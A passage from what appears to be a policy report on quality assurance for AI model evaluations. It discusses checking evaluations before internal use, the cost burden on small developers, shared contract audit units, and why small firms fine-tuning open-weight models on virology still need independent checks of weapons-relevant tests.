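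The unit should do some of this work before a company uses a model internally, rather than waiting for its public release. A model can cause harm inside a company before any customer uses it, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover internal use. The unit should finish checking the relevant evaluations before employees give a new model access to code, credentials or other agents. This might also relieve some of the pressure before the public release. If staff use the model for six weeks first, the unit has time to inspect the harnesses and most of the tests, and can then concentrate on the final checkpoint.

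### The burden on smaller developers

Much of the cost of assurance is the same for small companies as for large ones. Begg and colleagues (2021) report a set-up budget of nearly $250,000 for each African laboratory, which outside funders helped to pay. The FDA estimated that its unfinished 2016 revision of the Good Laboratory Practice rules would cost each sponsor $15,700 to $31,600 a year. For dental-equipment firms with fewer than ten workers, it estimated the cost at 1.9 to 8.9 percent of annual sales, though it didn't know how many such firms ran safety studies.

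An AI developer with ten employees would have similar trouble. Hiring one full-time auditor would increase its staff by a tenth, and she might have nothing to inspect for months. Outside evaluations take staff time too, because somebody has to arrange secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having one employee coordinate the work.

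Small developers could share a contract quality assurance unit and use public harnesses that an outside body had already inspected. For example, one inspection of a version of AISI's Inspect software could serve dozens of companies, although each would still need to check its own settings. The shared unit would need strict confidentiality rules because it would see unreleased models from competing developers.

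Exempting companies just because they are small would be risky. A five-person company can take a powerful open-weight model, train it further on virology and publish the result. The company probably doesn't need 40 evaluations or a permanent audit department, but someone independent should check the one test that shows whether the new model could help make a weapon.
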